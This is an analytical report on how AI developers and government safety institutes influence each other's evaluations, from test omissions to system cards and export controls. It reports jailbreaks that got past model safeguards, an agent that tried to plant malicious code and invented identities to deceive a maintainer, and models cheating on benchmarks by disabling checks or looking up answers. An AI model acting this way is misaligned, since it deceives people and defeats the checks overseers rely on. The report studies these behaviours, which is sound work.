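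The network's July guide partly meets the Princeton researchers' requests. It tells evaluators to run several trials per question, keep full logs and consider worst-case results when assessing risks. But it treats repeated trials mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty, whereas the researchers wanted consistency reported as a result in its own right. The network cites their paper on agents, but its guide does not cover agents.

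### Jobs, products and whole systems

The broadest criticism of what evaluators measure comes from an older report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024). Between January and April 2024, its researchers interviewed 16 experts at AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups, and reviewed existing evaluations. They concluded that current tests seemed to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the public or regulators. These two possible motives are hard to separate, since the same test could serve both.

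Their survey of existing tests gives a better indication of why some subjects were missing. Bias already had plenty of tests. One, ToxiGen, used 270,000 statements, half of them toxic, about 13 minority groups. The researchers found very few direct tests of overreliance, meaning misplaced trust in a model's answers, and none designed specifically to measure whether a model could increase surveillance or censorship.

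Governments have since filled some of these gaps, but not the last one. CAISI tests whether Chinese models give censored answers, which is different from testing whether a police force could use an American model to monitor people.

The effects of AI on work are difficult to measure by testing a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of a 2023 study by Eloundou and others, which estimated whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for tasks from more than 1,000 American occupations. If a model halves the time needed to write a report, an employer might dismiss half the writers or order twice as many reports. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so researchers need data on wages and hiring to find out which happened. OpenAI researchers led the study, which counts against the idea that developers simply want nobody to study AI's effects on jobs.

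Testing whole systems is easier, but it measures something different. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will link to a shop or a virus. Whether the email does harm depends on the sender, the spam filter and the reader. Stanford HAI (2024) cited the essay in its advice to the US institute.

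Tests of the bare model still matter because attackers can get around safeguards. But to find out whether a bank's chatbot gives bad advice about debt, an evaluator has to test the chatbot itself, with the bank's instructions and documents.

NIST has begun to move in this direction. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft it published in August 2026, describes how an organisation can assess an AI system's real-world effects by putting together a set of tests that suits its own goals. NIST also lists a report on monitoring AI systems after release and an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. None of this requires a private company to test a product it already sells.

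### What did developers ask for?

Reading developers' comments on AI 800-2 would be the easiest way to judge their influence on it, but CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received. The civil rights groups and the Princeton researchers released their own comments. The industry's requests are easier to see in an earlier consultation. In July 2024 the US institute published a draft of NIST AI 800-1, a guide to preventing misuse of powerful models, and several industry groups published their responses.

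The Frontier Model Forum (2024), the leading developers' joint body, asked the institute to explicitly assess "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. It also asked the institute to warn developers against publishing too much about their tests, and to distinguish between models and systems.

A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 20% of novices complete a dangerous exercise with a search engine, and three successive models raise this to 24%, 28% and 32%. Each model adds only four percentage points over the one before it, but the last adds 12 over the search engine. A developer that always used the newest rival model as its baseline could report a small marginal risk indefinitely.

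The second draft, from January 2025, included marginal risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on updated guidelines*. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta helped found, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, one of which was marginal risk.

The industry probably had some influence here, but NIST was already moving in the same direction. In the first draft, NIST told developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker, including other AI models. Another government agency had defined marginal risk that summer, and academics, including Kapoor, had promoted the idea before that. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter rules for AI companies, also welcomed changes that matched its own requests.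 Because so many groups can claim credit for the same draft, their claims are weak evidence of who changed it.

The Forum's comments are more informative about the omissions. In a 2024 footnote, it accepted that marginal risk is the wrong approach to harmful bias, because whether a system is biased at all matters more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. In comments on a planned testing standard, Frontier Model Forum (2025) again asked for separate tests of models and systems, and noted that some risks can be measured only in a particular application.

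Developers have good reasons to want tests of whole systems, because these tests include their safeguards and shift some of the work to their customers. If developers controlled the choice of tests, we would expect more testing of whole systems, not less.

In the same 2025 comments, the Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI that drew on the Forum's own technical reports. That would increase developers' influence. NIST's August 2026 draft instead describes one flexible method for all kinds of AI, though NIST could still adopt the request elsewhere.

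Developers also encouraged the American institute to concentrate on security. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum (2025) said its own work was mainly about cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked the government to support more national security testing. OpenAI proposed that the institute might focus more on national security and competitiveness, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Three months later, the institute became CAISI, and its new focus was much like the one they had suggested. But neither proposal is known to have asked for an end to work on discrimination, and the new administration had made clear that it disliked that work before either proposal arrived.

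### Which causes fit which omissions?

| Omission | Most likely cause | Developers' known part |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, in Britain and the United States | Ministers' and the president's priorities | No known request to drop it |
| Discrimination, in the EU's compulsory list | A mixture of lobbying, legal interpretation and politics | Google and Microsoft asked for the change |
| Reliability | Cost, and a focus on what attackers can do | Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents |
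| Effects on work | A model test cannot measure them well | OpenAI has studied them itself |
| Products already on sale | Other regulators' duties, and institutes' limited staff | The Forum supports testing risks in applications |
| Whole systems | Interest in what a model can do without safeguards | The Forum has repeatedly asked for system tests |
| Use for surveillance | Unclear, though governments' own agencies use AI for this | None known |

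The evidence that government policy could explain a gap in the tests, without any objection from developers, is strongest for discrimination in the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. In his AI Action Plan, he then told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. When the civil rights groups asked NIST to recommend tests for disparate impact, they were asking it to go against the president's policy.

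The lack of a workable measure can't explain why Britain left out bias, because UK AISI had already run its own bias test on career advice. Ministers announced the change, and no public record shows that a developer encouraged it.

The argument that other regulators cover discrimination is only partly convincing. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against a landlord or bank that breaks equality law, and the American housing department has similar duties, but they usually deal with one organisation at a time. If a hundred landlords use the same biased model, a regulator may treat the complaints as unrelated, while an institute that tested the model could find the common cause.

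Developers may also have influenced the omissions less directly, through the kind of testing governments took up. In a 2024 comment to NIST, Wichita State University and others divided AI evaluation into several schools. They described "evals", the school concerned with extreme or harmful capabilities, as the newest, the closest to AI developers and the furthest from traditional testing. UK AISI and CAISI have mostly worked within the evals school, with some of the same people.

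An institute that starts from this tradition will naturally test whether a model can help make a weapon before it tests whether a lender's chatbot treats customers fairly. This is plausibly cultural capture, but national security officials would have started with weapons too. Reliability is a better test of whether cultural capture or the government's own aims explain the choice, because a government that buys AI for its hospitals and tax offices needs agents that work, whatever their developers find interesting. If CAISI's evaluations for federal buyers still measure only accuracy, habits inherited from the developers' field will be a more likely explanation than the government's aims.

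## Do developers adopt the governments' tests in turn?

Governments have taken tests, staff and vocabulary from AI developers. If developers also take tests from governments, a similarity between the two is weaker evidence of capture, because either side could have copied the other. Dates help to show which side used a test first, and a developer's stated reasons may show whether the government's test affected its decisions. What the developer gave up also matters. A company can easily quote a government's results in a system card, and may look more credible for it, but it would lose customers if it delayed a launch because of those results.

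### Software that both sides use

Inspect, which UK AISI released for free in May 2024, is the most widely used government-built tool. An evaluator writes a script that contains the tasks, the tools a model may use and the scoring rule. Inspect then gives the tasks to the model, scores the results and logs each step. In an example from AISI's documentation, the same script runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the evaluator changes little more than the model's name. This makes it easier to compare companies, because every model gets the same tools and scoring.

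AISI names two outside groups that rely on Inspect: Apollo Research, which switched from its own testing software to Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR, which built its evaluation platform on top of it. Government bodies in other countries also use Inspect, including the American centre. AISI has said that companies use its tools, but it does not name a frontier developer among Inspect's users.

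The best evidence of a developer using government evaluation software is Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri is based on Inspect and that Anthropic had used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so a leading developer's routine safety tests depend on Inspect, the British government's software.

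UK AISI then made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic wanted others to see Petri's results as neutral, so it has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect.

Sharing software is weak evidence that governments influence what developers measure, because a company can use Inspect to run whatever tests it likes. Inspect includes a library of more than 200 ready-made tests, but the AI Security Institute says it included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. A developer that picked a test from the library might already have been using it. Adopting Inspect also takes little effort, since it saves developers work.

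### Government results in system cards

Developers publish results from tests that only a government could have given them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, has four sections on UK AISI's work. They cover cyber attacks, safeguards, alignment and whether people can monitor a model through its written reasoning.

In the cyber section, Anthropic quotes the institute's conclusions at length. Mythos 5 finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither it nor any other model had finished "Doing Life", a newer 23-step range with antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than the others. It also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", the industrial range that Mythos Preview had completed.

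UK AISI built these ranges, and Anthropic says it left the choice of cyber tests to the institute, so the British government was first here. The tests' effect on the product is harder to find. Anthropic released Fable 5 with extra filters against hacking, and it attributes that decision to the model's strong performance on "our evaluations". Those included an internal test on the Firefox browser, in which the model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts. The British results agreed with Anthropic's own and may have made the company more confident, but it would probably have added the filters anyway.

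Anthropic made a much more expensive decision in April 2026, when it chose not to release Mythos Preview to the general public, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". UK AISI's tests that month supported this judgement, since the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. But Anthropic had its own results, and its stated reason doesn't depend on the institute's.

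In the June system card, Anthropic also reported scores on ExploitBench, the academic hacking benchmark, about a month before CAISI used it in its report on GLM-5.2. Both may simply have wanted a harder test. Anthropic had stopped running Cybench because scores were too high to show improvement, and CAISI had already replaced it.

A government test led OpenAI to change its safeguards. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives CAISI's and UK AISI's cyber tests their own sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

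The order of events and the reason are both fairly clear in this case. The fixes probably took only some engineers' time, since OpenAI is not known to have delayed the launch. Fixing a flaw is different from adopting a test, because a company could fix everything UK AISI found and still judge its next model entirely by its own measures.

### What happened when the government took a model offline

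On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government put export controls on both models. This intervention did not start with a government test. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and it suspended them for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

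The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers with access to the report could check it.

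Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's test can't have been the reason for the new filter, because the old safeguards had also done well on it. Anthropic changed its product because the government could keep the model off the market.

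Developers may end up supplying the measure for the next such dispute. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

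The first criterion is reasonable, but it would have given the Amazon finding a low score if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic hopes industry-wide rules will be based partly on the scale, and it has offered to contribute evaluations and tools that the government can apply to all developers. The government moved first in this case, but it could still end up judging jailbreaks on a scale that the companies wrote.

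Relations with the British institute were less settled. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

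The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers would explain why Anthropic withheld the new model, even if that embarrassing report played no part.

Anthropic also acted on the British findings. It acknowledged failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. In its later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI probably deserves some of the credit, though Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during other tests, which alone was reason to investigate. The pause was a real setback, but it delayed outside testing rather than a product.

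### Did CAISI's study of cheating change anyone's scores?

Developers could adopt a government's rules for scoring a test without adopting the test itself. CAISI gave them a chance to do so in late 2025, when it published a study of models that had passed its benchmarks in unintended ways.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator set it up. Suppose a model must fix a bug, and the scoring program checks only that an error message no longer appears. A model that deletes the line producing the message will pass without fixing the bug.

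CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a search tool with Inspect. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the tool gave each transcript to several AI reviewers, along with the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. The tool may have missed some cheating, so the cheating rates are minimums.

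| Benchmark | What the models did | Which models | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found published solutions online | GPT-5 (three cases) and o3 (one) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code in which someone had fixed the bug | o3 (two cases) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the scoring tests | o4-mini (five cases) | 0.2% |
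| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | Several from OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.8% |

All the models that CAISI caught succeeding this way were American, although it had also checked some Chinese ones. The errors therefore slightly inflated American developers' scores, but they were too rare to change the broad results. GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by about 33 points on Cybench, and three such successes on 40 challenges could account for at most 7.5 of those points. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, and none guessed correctly.

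CAISI took its coding tests offline and limited internet use in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote its instructions so that a model now fails if it crashes a server without using the specified flaw. When CAISI checked transcripts that other evaluators had posted, it found that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access before CAISI did.

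No developer is known to have changed its scoring because of CAISI's study. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified three months later, but its reasons were training data and faulty tests, and Anthropic dropped Cybench because it had become too easy. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, presumably to stop models from finding the answers online. The blocklist resembles CAISI's advice, but CAISI called such limits a common precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic had also described models gaming coding tests before the study, so the government may have got the concern from them.

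In July 2026 Britain's AISI published its own study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

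More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute concluded that the cheating rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. A developer that adopted this measure might have to change its training to improve its score, which would be a much bigger commitment than taking a test offline.

### What changed after Seoul

Governments more clearly influence whether companies publish capability thresholds. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, and others joined later.

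According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework that set out the level at which a risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it. If it couldn't keep a risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

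Three of them already had such frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement, which suggests that the approaching summit may have led the company to publish sooner.

The other companies are better evidence of government influence. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit, though xAI's was only a draft. Microsoft and Amazon referred to the Seoul commitments in theirs. The timing and these references suggest that governments prompted the frameworks, and it is hard to think of another reason for four competitors to publish such similar documents within a few weeks.

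However, the idea originated with a developer, Anthropic, which had published the first policy of this kind. At Seoul, governments helped spread its approach to its competitors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that the frameworks published by then had a lot in common, including plans to test models during training as well as before and after release. If a government office now finds similar thresholds at several companies, the similarity may be partly a result of governments' own diplomacy.

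Publishing a framework demands little of a company, because each company chooses its own thresholds. The promise to stop developing a model could constrain a company severely, but only if the model crosses one of those thresholds. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed that promise at the time but said the commitments would need to be backed by regulation.

Some signatories have not even published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu without one, and notes that IBM only summarised its existing practices. The commitments were voluntary, so none of these companies faced a legal penalty for missing the deadline.
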